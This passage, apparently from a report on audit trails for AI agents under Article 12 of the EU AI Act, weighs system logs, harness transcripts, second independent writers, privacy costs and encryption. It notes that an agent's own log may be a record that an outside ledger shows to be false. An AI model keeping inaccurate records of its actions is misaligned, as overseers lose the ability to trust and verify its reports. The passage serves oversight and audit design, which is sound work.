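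*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) treats the first two as companions that both serve Article 12. If they are published on their listed dates, companies will have about six months before the first deadline.

AIMS is the most specific about agents. According to Zhao, it requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to let an investigator reconstruct both what the agent did and what it was allowed to do. The seven minimum fields include the requested action, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent deleted a folder without recording which one. AIMS is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

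### Whether a system log would be enough

A system log could meet part of Article 12. It is automatic, can run for the system's lifetime, and would help identify modifications, because the collector can record the writes involved in replacing the model file or updating the harness. Six months of compact logs from a lightly used board would also fit on an ordinary memory card.

The system log probably wouldn't be enough on its own as an audit trail. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the log may show that the agent read the application and wrote a result, but not what it concluded or why. That information is in the model traffic and the harness's transcript. A biometric system would have the same problem, since the system log wouldn't contain the match or its verification. AIMS also calls for the agent's permissions, which are recorded elsewhere.

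A harness's log alone might be enough under Article 12, which doesn't mention protection against tampering or require a second writer. A company could therefore comply using a record that Hearsay's outside ledger would show to be false. It would still have to keep that record for the required six months. OpenClaw's runtime logs last only 24 hours, but its transcripts could be kept long enough.

Zhao proposes that future guidance should require each deployment to name a second writer for every important kind of action and to compare the two records routinely. For file changes and new processes on a small board, a protected kernel collector is an obvious candidate. For payments or emails, the bank's or mail server's record would be better because it shows what reached the outside world.

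### The privacy cost of a second record

Keeping an operating-system log alongside the agent's own record creates a second record of people's private lives. System logs usually leave out file contents, but names can still reveal a lot, such as a file called `resignation-letter.odt` or a nightly connection to a dating site. Command lines can contain passwords, and the times of events on a home device can show when people are awake or away. If the collector records the whole host, the log includes everyone who uses that computer, including people who have never spoken to the agent.

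Harness files are even more revealing. Gruber and Hilgert found full conversations, photos and voice notes that users had sent, and a profile of the user's projects and preferences. Telegram messages included the sender's name and account number. The same folder contained access keys for model providers and messaging accounts, so an auditor who receives a complete copy from the owner could impersonate the agent.

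Copies of model traffic are at least as sensitive as the transcripts, because they include whatever the agent read and passed to its model. The outside evidence in the Hearsay study also depended on the provider keeping every call, and some owners choose a local model specifically to avoid that.

Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and storage time. This works well when the claim to be checked is chosen in advance. For example, to check whether the agent ever read `device.key`, a collector could record only reads of that file. But owners often don't know what they need to check until something has gone wrong, and a log limited to an earlier question may not help them.

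Encryption makes this choice easier. The board could encrypt each batch of detailed entries with a key that only the owner or an auditor holds, so an intruder who copied the card couldn't read the batches already encrypted. A Merkle proof can then show a customer one relevant entry without disclosing the others. Recording only the agent's account would protect the other people who use the board, but it would lose the links that run through their programs.

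The owner should eventually delete old entries, and can do so in a hash-chained log by deleting the contents of a batch and keeping only its hash. The rest of the chain stays verifiable. However, the log can no longer show that the agent did not access the key during the deleted period, so the owner should settle any open dispute before deleting the batch.
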